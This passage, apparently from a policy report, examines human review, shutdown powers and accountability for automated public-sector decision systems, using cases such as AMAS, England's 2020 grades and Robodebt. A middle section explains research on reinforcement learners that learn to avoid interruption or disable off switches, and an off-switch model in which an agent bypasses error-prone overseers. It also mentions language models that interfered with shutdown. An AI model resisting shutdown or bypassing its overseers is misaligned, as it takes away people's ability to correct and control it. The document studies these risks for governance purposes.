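The last of these safeguards would have produced the most useful evidence, but there seem to be no published figures on how often advisers departed from the score. The programme never reached full use. According to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*, AMS had to delete its work on AMAS in autumn 2020, and its head, Johannes Kopf, said after the 2025 ruling that it would not revive the system. He valued the lost work at around €2.5 million. The court's description of how advisers would use the score therefore rests mainly on AMS's plans and instructions.

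Poland shows why such plans need checking. From 2014 its jobcentres used a questionnaire and a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Counsellors could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. Some counsellors lacked time to think about the result or feared trouble with their supervisors. The low rate suggests that the counsellors' judgement played little part, though it doesn't prove that the profiles were wrong.

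The Austrian court was entitled to find that advisers were free to disagree, but a judge can hardly tell from a training manual whether they would have noticed a bad score. NEGZ similarly says that authorities in general need considerable effort to prove that their measures against automation bias are effective.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice unexpected results, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They should also remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

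Under another article, the public body using the system must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to the National Law Review, these duties require substantive oversight even where a human formally makes the decision. That closes part of the gap left by the word "solely" in the GDPR.

The rules on overseers are still too vague as operational duties, because they describe what an overseer should be able to do but not what share of errors the overseer must catch. An office could send its staff on a course about automation bias and record that they are aware of it. Awareness may not help much if staff, like the caseworkers in Los Angeles, can't tell when the system is wrong. The requirement that two people confirm a biometric identification is more concrete, because an inspector can check whether both did so. But two people looking at the same misleading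 screen may make the same mistake.

These duties were due to apply to systems for public benefits, hiring and other listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards that suppliers would use to show compliance weren't ready. Many member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act. The new date is 2 December 2027. Without the standards, suppliers have no agreed way to show that a product meets Article 14's requirement that people can oversee it effectively. The delay would be useful if it led to standards that required tests with real users and deliberately wrong outputs.

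The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has been more specific about when a person must step in. According to NEGZ, its law requires an official to take over if a case has special circumstances, if the system reports a technical problem, or if the program worked correctly but the result defeats the purpose of the rule. Ms Novak's refusal might not meet any of these conditions. The program reported no problem, and her circumstances are unusual only to someone who already knows that the program mishandles corrected wage reports.

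### Ten minutes for each refusal

Suppose the benefits office responds to criticism by having staff review every refusal before the letter goes out. Five reviewers share 200 refusals a day, so each has 40 files and, in a seven-hour day, about ten minutes per file. In that time a reviewer has to read the claim, check the income and address, look for anything unusual and record a decision.

After the update, 50 of the 200 refusals are wrong. If the reviewers catch 30% of these errors, they correct 15 and send out the other 35. The 15 people whose refusals are corrected are much better off, and the office can truthfully say that a human checked every refusal. But the office now sends out more wrong refusals each day than it did before the update, when it made ten errors and had no reviewers.

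The 30% is an assumption, and a better-designed process might do much better. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the American food-stamp programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they examine. At that rate the benefits office would send out only ten wrong letters. But the simulated reviewers examine cases flagged by an AI system whose flags are correct four times in five. A reviewer who knows that most of her files contain an error, and roughly where it is, has an easier job than one who checks 200 refusals that the program presents as correct. The 80% is also an input to the simulation, so it can't be used to predict what an office's own staff would achieve.

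The reviewers in the benefits office see only refusals, so even if they judged every one correctly, they would also miss the 40 people a day whom the updated program wrongly pays.

The office could use the same staff better by having one reviewer examine 20 randomly chosen refusals in depth, with 21 minutes for each. The other four would share the remaining 180 and still have more than nine minutes a file. With the alarm described earlier, the office would probably discover the fault on the first day. It could then look for everyone affected, including people whose refusals the other four had upheld without noticing the fault.

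Even the quick reviews can reveal a fault if someone combines the results. Fifteen corrections in one day, most of them for a wage counted twice, are a strong sign that the program has changed, but each of the five reviewers might see only three and blame bad luck. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) deals with this by giving different people different jobs. In its example of a system for assessing job applicants, one overseer can set aside the AI's evaluation and judge an applicant independently. Another watches the system as a whole and can warn colleagues or switch off the evaluation, while a compliance overseer can also propose a remedy for unfair results. In the benefits office, somebody would have to read all five reviewers' corrections every afternoon and be able to contact the people who run the program directly.

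### How an auditor could measure review

An outside auditor can check each condition for meaningful review, and whether the office learns from its reviewers' corrections.

| Condition | What the auditor measures | What would cause concern in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Whether reviewers can open the original evidence | The screen shows total earnings but not the separate wage reports |
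| Time | Minutes spent on each file, from the computer's log | Reviewers close most files in under two minutes |
| Competence | How many known errors reviewers catch, and how many correct refusals they overturn | They catch only 30% of the errors |
| Authority | Whether reversals take effect, and how managers treat staff who make many | Staff have a target for files closed but none for errors found |
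| Follow-up | How long repeated corrections take to reach the people who maintain the program | Nobody compares the five reviewers' corrections |

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but also the easiest to misread, because it doesn't show whether reviewers overturned the right refusals. Before the update, reviewers who caught 30% of the ten daily errors would overturn three of 200 refusals, or 1.5%. Afterwards, with 50 errors a day, they would overturn 15, or 7.5%, so a sudden rise is worth investigating. But reviewers who reversed 15 refusals at random would also have a rate of 7.5%. On average, they would correct fewer than four real errors and pay more than 11 people who don't qualify. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading correction rates together with the reasons for them, the time spent and a close review of individual cases.

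The auditor can test whether reviewers recognise mistakes by planting some. She prepares test claims with known answers, including some with corrected wage reports, and mixes them with the real files so that reviewers can't tell them apart. The system must stop these claims before they produce letters or payments. If reviewers catch 12 of 40 planted errors, the best estimate of their detection rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 18% to 45%. If they caught the same share of 200 planted errors, the range would narrow to roughly 24% to 37%. The auditor should also plant correct refusals, because a reviewer who overturns everything would catch every error.

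Planted claims show whether reviewers notice errors, but not how much the program's recommendation influences them. To measure that, the auditor could remove the recommendation from a random selection of files and ask reviewers to decide from the evidence alone. If they approve 20% of comparable claims without the recommendation but only 8% when they can see the word "refuse", the recommendation is influencing their decisions. The Austrian supreme administrative court wanted a similar question answered about AMAS, and an experiment like this would answer it better than the advisers' job descriptions. Justice Kanfi-Steinitz suggested a related check in *Nevo Ben Cohen v. Ramat Gan Municipality* (2026), an Israeli judgment translated by Afik Law, writing that authorities might have to compare a system's results with similar decisions made by people.

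Reviewers may object that planted files are a trap, and managers could use the results to punish the slowest or least confident member of staff. The auditor can reduce that risk by reporting results for the whole team and first checking whether the screen, workload or training led people to miss errors. If five experienced people all miss the same duplicated payment, their working conditions are probably the cause.

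The office should have to publish the detection rate and set a minimum for it in advance. If the rate falls below that minimum, the office should treat its refusals as automated decisions when it tells people about their rights, even if a person signed the letters.

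## Stopping a system and undoing what it did

An office can learn from planted errors that its reviewers miss most mistakes, but it still has to do something about the program that makes them. Switching the program off may leave 2,000 claims a day undecided, and it doesn't help the people the program has already refused. Interruptibility means that authorised people can halt a system in time to matter, without the system or the organisation around it preventing them. A system isn't interruptible if it learns to avoid its off switch, or if the office's director can't use the switch because too many claims would go undecided.

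### Four powers

People who demand that a government "stop the algorithm" may be asking for any of four things.

| Power | Usual legal form | Technical form | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt new decisions | An injunction, which orders someone to stop doing something | Disable the program or return to an earlier version | The faulty version refuses nobody else |
| Suspend the effects of decisions | A stay, which puts a decision on hold until the court rules | Hold letters, payments and deadlines in a queue | Ms Novak's one month to respond stops running |
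| Reverse past decisions | A quashing order, which sets a decision aside | Rerun saved claims and correct the records | The office pays Ms Novak what it owes her |
| Withdraw the authority to use the system | Repeal of the law behind it, or expiry of a time-limited permission | Cancel the program's access to files and payments | Nobody can restart the program without new permission |

A director can do much of this without a court, but no single power does all of it. A stay works well when the office is about to cut someone's benefit, because the payments continue. It does little for Ms Novak, who has never received the benefit, because putting a refusal on hold doesn't start any payments. She needs an order for interim payments or a quick reversal.

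Since 2022, English judges have been able to delay a quashing order or limit its effect on what has already happened. This can prevent chaos when thousands of people have relied on a decision, but it could also leave earlier refusals in place.

Withdrawing authority usually affects only the future. For example, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets the European Parliament or the Council revoke certain rule-making powers of the European Commission at any time, but rules the Commission has already made under those powers stay in force. This makes sense for rules that businesses have followed in good faith. If a legislature repealed the law behind a benefits program on the same terms, every wrong refusal of benefits would stand, so the repeal should also state what happens to past decisions.

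### The stop button in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, which sets the rules for overseers, requires suppliers to enable them to intervene in a high-risk system or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state" (paragraph 4(e), amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*). Overseers must also be able to reverse particular outputs, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to find and correct thousands of earlier ones.

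A factory robot can usually just stand still to be safe, but if a benefits program stops, nobody gets paid. For the benefits office, a safe state might mean that existing payments continue, an earlier version of the program handles simple claims, and staff take the rest. The supplier can't decide alone what the safe state should be, because it depends on how many staff the office has.

With agents, stopping the system can also leave work half-finished. Timcke (2025) considers it a useful safeguard to require that people can interrupt agents at any time, but notes that stopping one gracefully in the middle of a task can be difficult. If someone halted Ajman's licensing assistant at the wrong moment, a shopkeeper might have a renewed tenancy contract but an expired trade licence. Timcke also sees value in being able to reverse an agent's actions, as the financial system can with some transactions.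 Designers could have an agent prepare every step before carrying them all out together, so that an interruption leaves either all of the changes in place or none of them.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a public body to suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think the system may present a risk, even when used as instructed. The body must also tell the supplier and the supervisory authority without undue delay. The article sets a more exact rule for police who use facial recognition on recorded images to search for a particular suspect. They generally need authorisation from a judge or other authority, in advance or within 48 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop that use immediately and delete the personal data linked to it. An inspector can check both steps, and the deletion undoes at least part of what the system did.

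These duties begin in December 2027 for public benefits. The amended Act gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless someone significantly changes a system's design sooner. An office that already has a program without a proper stop procedure may have just over four years from the amendment's adoption to add one.

### Programs that learn to avoid interruption

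Someone with the necessary access and authority can switch off a program that follows hand-written rules. Programs that learn by trial and error can be harder to stop. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually favours those with higher rewards. If people keep interrupting an action that brings a high reward, the program may learn to avoid the interruptions.

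*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses a warehouse robot to illustrate how shutting a system down can change what it learns. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which its owners consider more important. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it gets no reward. Outdoor work therefore averages only 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the person only meant to keep it dry. A more capable program might learn to disable its off switch.

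A benefits agent could develop a similar habit. If its reward depends on how many claims it closes, and staff often halt it when it handles claims involving foreign pensions, it may learn to leave those claims until last. People with foreign pensions would then wait longer, though no one would see the agent resist an instruction.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to have the program learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. An interruption temporarily replaces the program's actions with ones the designers have chosen, such as stopping all movement. Whether this distorts learning depends on how the program updates its estimate of what each action is worth. Q-learning, a standard method, moves the estimate towards

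r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and the last term is the estimated value of the best action available in the next situation, s′. It uses the best next action even if an operator forces the program to do something else, so the interruption doesn't make the earlier action look worse. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action that really comes next, including a forced one, and therefore does learn to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong repair it by substituting the action the program would have chosen.

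Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee applies in the long run, after the program has explored its surroundings thoroughly. To allow this exploration, the program must sometimes carry on after someone has pressed the button, though less and less often as it learns. That may be tolerable in a simulation, but not in an office where the program is deciding real claims. The proofs also assume that the designers have specified the right reward, and they cover only the forms of interruption the designers have provided. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether their approach would extend easily to policy-search methods, which adjust a program's behaviour directly. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models, so the proof for Q-learning gives little assurance about a language-model agent in a government office.

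### When a machine does better by deferring

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask in *The Off-Switch Game* when a machine that calculates consequences would leave its off switch alone. In their model, a robot moves first. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to allow the plan or switch the robot off. The robot aims to benefit the person but isn't certain what would.

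Suppose an agent proposes an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who never made mistakes would allow the good action and block the bad one, so waiting would be worth 8. If the person instead makes the wrong choice at rate e, whichever kind of action it is, waiting is worth

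0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

The expected benefit of deferring is more than 4 only if e, the chance that the person is wrong, is below one third. An agent that maximises expected benefit would therefore defer to someone who is wrong 20% of the time but bypass someone who is wrong 40% of the time.

The threshold falls quickly as the agent becomes more confident. If it puts the chance of a good outcome at 95%, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so it should defer only to a person who errs less than about 9.5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version, in which uncertainty about the goal strengthens the reason to defer and human error weakens it. They compare the extreme case to a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling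 game* (2025) revisits the model and describes the same danger in a robot that is too sure of what people want and regards them as irrational.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent with too little confidence in its own judgement is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

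Using a single error rate makes weak reviewers look worse than they may be. Suppose reviewers in the first example block only 30% of harmful actions but never block a good one. Waiting for them is worth 8 − 0.7 × 4 = 5.2, still better than acting alone. They could block up to 15% of good actions before that advantage disappeared.

The calculation assumes that nothing is lost by waiting and that the agent aims to benefit the person. The original model also has only one decision, and the agent can learn more about the goal only from the person's response. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources of information might do better by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding.

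A more basic weakness of the model for government is that the agent defers only because it expects the person to be right. A clerk who thinks an injunction is mistaken still has to obey it, although the office can appeal. The model also does not specify whose benefit counts when a minister, a reviewer and Ms Novak want different things. A public body can welcome an agent that tends to accept correction, but people other than the agent should have the power to stop it, for example staff who can cancel its access to the payment system. Tests so far suggest that language models usually accept being shut down, though some have interfered with the shutdown.

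### Why offices keep a faulty system running

An office's reliance on a program can make a shutdown harder than any current program could make it. If the benefits office stopped automating and staff spent ten minutes on each of its 2,000 daily claims, it would need 48 people working seven-hour days. If it had kept only five, they would decide about 210 claims a day, and nearly 1,800 more would join the backlog. Each day, the shutdown would spare 50 people a wrong refusal but delay money for most of the 1,800 whom the program would have paid. A director who leaves the program on may be justified, but only because the office earlier gave up its alternatives.

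Lost skills are harder to replace than lost staff. Kentucky withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, but social work there remained automated and less skilled, according to Bogiatzis-Gibbons in *Beyond Individual Accountability*. Idaho had a similar difficulty with its care budgets. Almost three years after the deadline, it still had nothing to replace the old program.

Returning to the previous version would often be better than a complete halt. In the benefits office, it would cut wrong refusals from 50 a day to 10 without needing 48 clerks. But the supplier may hold the only copy of that version, or may have stopped supporting it. The contract may require the office to keep paying during a suspension, or the claims data may be in a format that only the supplier's product can read. The office can negotiate these terms much more easily before it signs the contract than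 after it discovers the fault.

Money already spent on a bad program often affects whether an office stops using it. It shouldn't, since continuing won't recover the money, but a director who publicly defended the purchase would have to admit a mistake. Incentives set by superiors can make stopping even harder. In the UAE, the government judges ministers partly on how fast they adopt the new standards for AI agents, so suspending an agent could damage a minister's assessment. Even an explicit order to stop may have little effect, as when the IRS responded to missing assessments under the OMB memorandum by promising to finish them later.

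Expiry dates make stopping the default. If permission to use each version lapses after a year unless the director renews it and publishes the version's error rate, officials have to justify continuing rather than stopping. A working fallback should be ready to take over when permission lapses, because otherwise a missed renewal could leave thousands of people without money.

The office can also make human control part of its regular duties by rehearsing a shutdown. Twice a year, without warning the team that runs the program, an inspector could order a halt, time how long automated letters keep going out, and check whether the fallback can handle a normal day's claims. The office would have to fix whatever failed before it could renew its permission to run the program.

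### England's four-day exam algorithm

England withdrew a national grading algorithm in August 2020 after four days. The government had cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had advised ministers to hold exams with social distancing or, failing that, to delay them, with calculated grades as the last resort. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, chose calculated grades. Schools estimated each student's grade and ranked their students in each subject. A statistical model then adjusted the results, based partly on the school's past performance.

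Students received their A-level results, which decide university places, on Thursday 13 August. The model had lowered around 39% of the schools' grades, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*. Williamson had promised that students could appeal on the basis of mock exams. In the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020), Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that Ofqual published rules for those appeals at about three on Saturday afternoon. He said that Williamson phoned that evening to object, the board met at around ten, and Ofqual took the rules down. By Sunday evening, he said, Ofqual had decided to abandon the calculated grades.

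In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, Taylor (2020) announced on Monday that each student would receive the higher of the school's estimate and the calculated grade. This reversed A-level decisions that students had already received. It also stopped calculated grades from being used alone for GCSEs, the exams taken at about 16, before those results came out later that week.

The grades were probably replaced so quickly mainly because a replacement already existed. Schools had submitted their estimates in June for use in the model, so Ofqual had another grade on file for every student. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* records that all four countries of the UK, which had used different models, reissued grades based on the schools' submissions. Without those estimates, ministers could still have condemned the algorithm,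 but they would have had no other grades to issue.

The harm was also unusually visible. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning, and many had a teacher who could tell them what the school had expected. Universities were about to allocate places, so ministers couldn't wait for a long inquiry. Each student kept the higher grade, so the reversal didn't lower anyone's results. Reversing a decision is much harder when giving something to one person means taking it from another, as with a tender or a council flat.

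Officials had also concluded that individual appeals couldn't repair the damage. Taylor told the committee that the mock-exam route would probably, in effect, give 85% to 90% of candidates their school's grade, while a small number would miss out because they had no suitable mock result. In *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results*, Williamson (2020) said the process had produced more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve.

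The withdrawal came quickly after results day, but Ofqual had already discussed in June the problem of students whose grades differed sharply from their teachers' predictions. Its legal advice was that correcting these anomalies with extra rules would involve arbitrary judgements. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that the regulators had done little human review of individual grades before results day because they expected appeals to catch the problems. It considered the concerns about these students foreseeable.

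The reversal didn't put everything right. One member of the committee said he was receiving more complaints about the consequences of the U-turn than about the original A-level results. Taylor maintained that the model had given private schools less of an advantage than unadjusted grades would have, so the replacement may have been less fair in that respect. A new grade also couldn't guarantee a place on a university course that was already full.

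People refused by the benefits office get their letters separately and seldom have a second opinion to compare them with. Australians who received robodebt notices were in a similar position, and that scheme's averaging continued for about three years. The benefits office could still have what was most useful in England, an alternative answer for every person, if it ran the old version alongside the new one for a month after each update and saved both results. Each evening it would then have a list of the 80 or more people the two versions had treated differently.

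### Court orders and fast systems

England's algorithm produced its results once, and people then had time to dispute them. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) argue in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that the speed and coordination of AI could make it harder for judges to stop unlawful government action before it takes effect. People would then depend on remedies after the event, which are difficult to obtain against the US federal government and may be inadequate. They present this as a problem for researchers and don't cite a case in which it has happened.

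Ordinary software already acts faster than a court can. If a claimants' group needed 15 working days to notice the fault in the benefits office's program, instruct lawyers and obtain an injunction, the program would meanwhile have wrongly refused 750 people. Agents can also carry out the steps that follow a decision. If an immigration agency decided on a Friday evening to cancel 60,000 residence permits, human officials would need months to do it, and lawyers could challenge the first cases while the rest were waiting. A group of agents might cancel every permit, notify employers and close bank accounts before the courts opened on Monday.

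A program can also undo mistakes quickly, restoring 60,000 permits as fast as it cancelled them. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter's concern is therefore strongest where a mistake has effects outside the computer system. Restoring a permit doesn't give its holder back a job lost in the meantime, or return a person whom officers have already put on a plane.

O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether designers could make government AI comply with court orders automatically. That might work for a narrow order, such as one to stop cancelling permits under a particular regulation. But many orders need interpretation, and anyone who could forge an order could use an automatic channel to shut down a public service. It seems safer to require that a named official be on duty at all hours to receive court orders, with the access needed to carry them out within an hour.

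Legislators could also slow down the decisions that do most harm. A law could require agencies to wait five working days before a decision to end someone's benefit or permit takes effect, except in real emergencies. It could also cap the number of such decisions an agency may make in a day without a senior official's signature. The 60,000 cancellations would hit the cap on Friday evening, and a judge would have a week to grant a stay. Approvals could still go out immediately. The delay would protect people who already have a benefit or permit, but it wouldn't help new claimants like Ms Novak, who would only wait longer for a refusal.

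### Forty days of wrong refusals

Suppose the benefits office has no human review and discovers the fault 40 working days after the update. By then the program has refused 8,000 people, 2,000 of them wrongly. If a daily sample had revealed the fault by the end of the second day, the program would have wrongly refused 100 people.

Returning to the old version fixes the problem for new claims, apart from the ten a day that it has always wrongly refused. The office should next suspend the deadlines. Ms Novak's letter gave her one month to respond, so about half of the 2,000 people have already missed their deadline. The office should reopen it for everyone refused since the update, because it doesn't yet know which refusals were wrong.

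The office can then run all 8,000 refused claims through the old version. That should identify the 1,600 people who were refused only because of the update, provided the office saved their original data. The other 400 are harder to find, because the old version would have refused them too. They make up one in 16 of the 6,400 remaining refusals. Five members of staff spending 21 minutes on each file would need 64 working days to check all 6,400. These 400 people are entitled to the same money as the first 1,600, though the office may be tempted to stop before finding them because the update didn't cause their errors.

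The update also led the office to pay at least 1,600 people who didn't qualify. The office can end those payments after giving notice. Demanding back money already paid would be harder to justify, because most of these people presumably answered every question honestly and have spent what they received. England let students keep the higher of two grades, and the office could similarly write off payments that resulted only from its own mistake, though taxpayers would bear the cost.

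Someone also has to correct the records. If the office later trains a model on past decisions, 2,000 wrong refusals will appear in the data as examples of people who should not be paid. Other agencies may have copied the refusals into their own files, which a rerun at the benefits office won't correct. If Ms Novak fell behind with her rent while she waited, she may lose her flat before eight weeks of back payments arrive.

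## Who bears responsibility when a system fails

If Ms Novak loses her flat, back payments won't return it, and somebody should have to answer for that. Responsibility, the final part of answerability, means that a court, a parliament or another overseer identifies someone, judges what they did and makes them face a consequence.

Convicting an official of a crime usually takes much more proof than making a government pay compensation. A government can owe people money for a mistake that no individual could have prevented, but a criminal court usually has to establish what the official knew and intended. An inquiry may therefore show beyond doubt that the state did wrong without identifying anyone who can be punished.

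### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally blame people only for what they could foresee and control. A machine that learns its rules from data, and perhaps keeps changing them in use, can do things that neither its programmer nor its operator could foresee or control. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to blame either of them in such cases.

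The model that marked benefit claimants down for frequent moves seems to fit his description, because nobody chose that criterion. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes a larger case, an invented city where one AI platform runs traffic, energy, policing and budgets, and the council lets it set its own intermediate goals. Investment shifts towards the neighbourhoods that already do well. The platform works as designed, yet no single official can fully explain how it traded one goal against another.

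Matthias's argument depends on what people have to foresee. The director can't predict which pattern a model will pick up, but anyone who buys one should expect it to pick up some that nobody wanted. She could have tested it on pairs of claims that differed only in the number of addresses. If she didn't, that was ordinary carelessness. If she tested and monitored it properly and a mistake still got through, perhaps nobody deserves blame, just as when a careful clerk misreads a smudged payslip. The office still has to pay what it owes in either case. Santoro's council likewise chose to let the platform set goals, and he wants elected officials to define beforehand which goals such a system may pursue.

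Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, was concerned that blame lands on the wrong person. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking while the software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who was at fault for not watching the road but had the least say in how the car worked. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

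The benefits office's five reviewers would also be the easiest people to discipline if a newspaper found that dozens of wrong refusals had gone out each day with their signatures. The director who gave them ten minutes to review each file might only have to promise more training.

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that AI doesn't have to create gaps like these. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost between an AI system and the organisation around it, and they attribute ethics sinks to design decisions. Penalties can't deter software, so people have to be held accountable. Staff must also be able to verify that a system is working correctly, and Schmitz and Bryson warn that digital systems don't automatically keep the records this requires. If a government assumes that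 AI is inherently unaccountable, it may not ask for those records, and the system it buys will then be unaccountable.

Caputo's dossier would provide some of those records, including the name of the official who approved each update. If the supplier installed an update overnight, whoever signed the contract allowing that would have to explain why. This answers Matthias well, because there is somebody to question even when nobody foresaw the mistake. But it doesn't ensure that anyone will ask the questions or act on the answers.

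### Robodebt

Responsibility for the failure of Australia's Robodebt scheme should have been easy to assign, because its software did not learn and its rules changed only when a person changed them. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission into the scheme, found that it used fixed business rules and was "extremely rigid".

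The central rule was simple enough to check by hand. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and receives a benefit for the other 13 fortnights, in which she earns nothing. Her income for the year is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, averaging makes it appear that the agency overpaid her by A$400 on each payment. The program would calculate a debt of 13 × A$400, or A$5,200, although she had reported her income correctly and owed nothing.

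Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. People on benefits often have casual or seasonal work, so the method was least reliable for the people the agency used it on. They then had to find payslips that might be several years old.

Between July 2015 and November 2019 the government unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people, according to Jones's *Fearful and forceless*. It collected roughly A$750 million of that. Some mothers told the royal commission that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

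The program did what officials had designed it to do, so accounts that blame a faulty algorithm exaggerate the software's part. Automation still mattered, because staff had previously looked into discrepancies themselves. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that Holmes called the removal of human intervention a key factor. At 20,000 notices a week, an unlawful shortcut that a few clerks might have taken became the standard treatment for hundreds of thousands of people.

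Officials had warning before the scheme began. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was in charge of benefits policy, advised that this kind of averaging was inconsistent with the law. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, made the proposal, and it went to cabinet without a plan to change the law. By the end of 2016 people were disputing their debts in public. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal struck down the use of averaging in numerous cases. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the department neither appealed against them nor changed its method. In 2018 an outside law firm advised Social Services, which left the advice in draft, that averaging was unlawful.

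The scheme ended when the government could no longer settle cases one at a time. In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The agency recalculated it as zero, which left the court with nothing to decide. Deanna Amato's lawyers then brought a second case, and that November the government conceded that her debt had no legal basis.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a blog post with extracts, quotes Commissioner Holmes calling Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Part of her report covers the lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner as checks that might have stopped the scheme but "did not or could not". In a sealed chapter, she referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission.

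In June 2024, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) declined to investigate the six people referred to it over Robodebt. It reasoned that the royal commission had already explored their conduct and that another inquiry "would not add value in the public interest", according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*. The NACC's inspector then found that its head had not sufficiently removed himself from the decision, given his professional connection with one of the six. After an independent review, the investigation began in April 2025.

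The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) ended its investigation into Australia's Robodebt scheme in March 2026 with findings of serious corrupt conduct against two former officials, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. It found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, who had initiated the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC attributed his failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments.

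Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecutors as a result. The NACC concluded that there was too little admissible evidence, partly because a criminal court could not use key admissions made at the NACC's hearings. Inquiries can make people talk because their answers can't be used to convict them, so getting a full explanation may mean giving up a punishment. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026) reports that the agency had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning, and that she called the outcome "grossly disappointing".

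No minister resigned over the scheme, and discipline inside the public service also achieved little. A separate inquiry found in 2024 that 12 officials, including two former department heads, had broken the code of conduct 97 times. Many had already left the public service, so nobody could demote or fine them. Holmes had recommended a law that would at least allow a formal finding against former officials.

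The state, and therefore taxpayers, has paid much more than any individual. It cancelled every debt based on averaging, and Morrison apologised in June 2020, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) records. The evidence Holmes uncovered then helped victims reopen their class action, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay them another A$475 million.

Holmes also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Australia still had neither in November 2026, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese report on a warning by the Centre for Public Integrity. The centre pointed to a tool that sets older people's home-care support and often underestimates what they need. Assessors are not allowed to correct its results. In September, an independent MP introduced a bill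 that would require agencies to disclose and explain automated decisions, and parliament is still considering it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents an advance towards the cost of registered childcare, and the parents pay the rest. For years, officials and judges took the law to mean that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their whole share had no right to any of the benefit. If childcare cost €12,000 in a year and the benefit covered €10,000, parents who could prove only €1,800 of their €2,000 share had to return the full €10,000. If the authority had reduced the benefit in proportion to the missing €200, the parents would have owed about €167.

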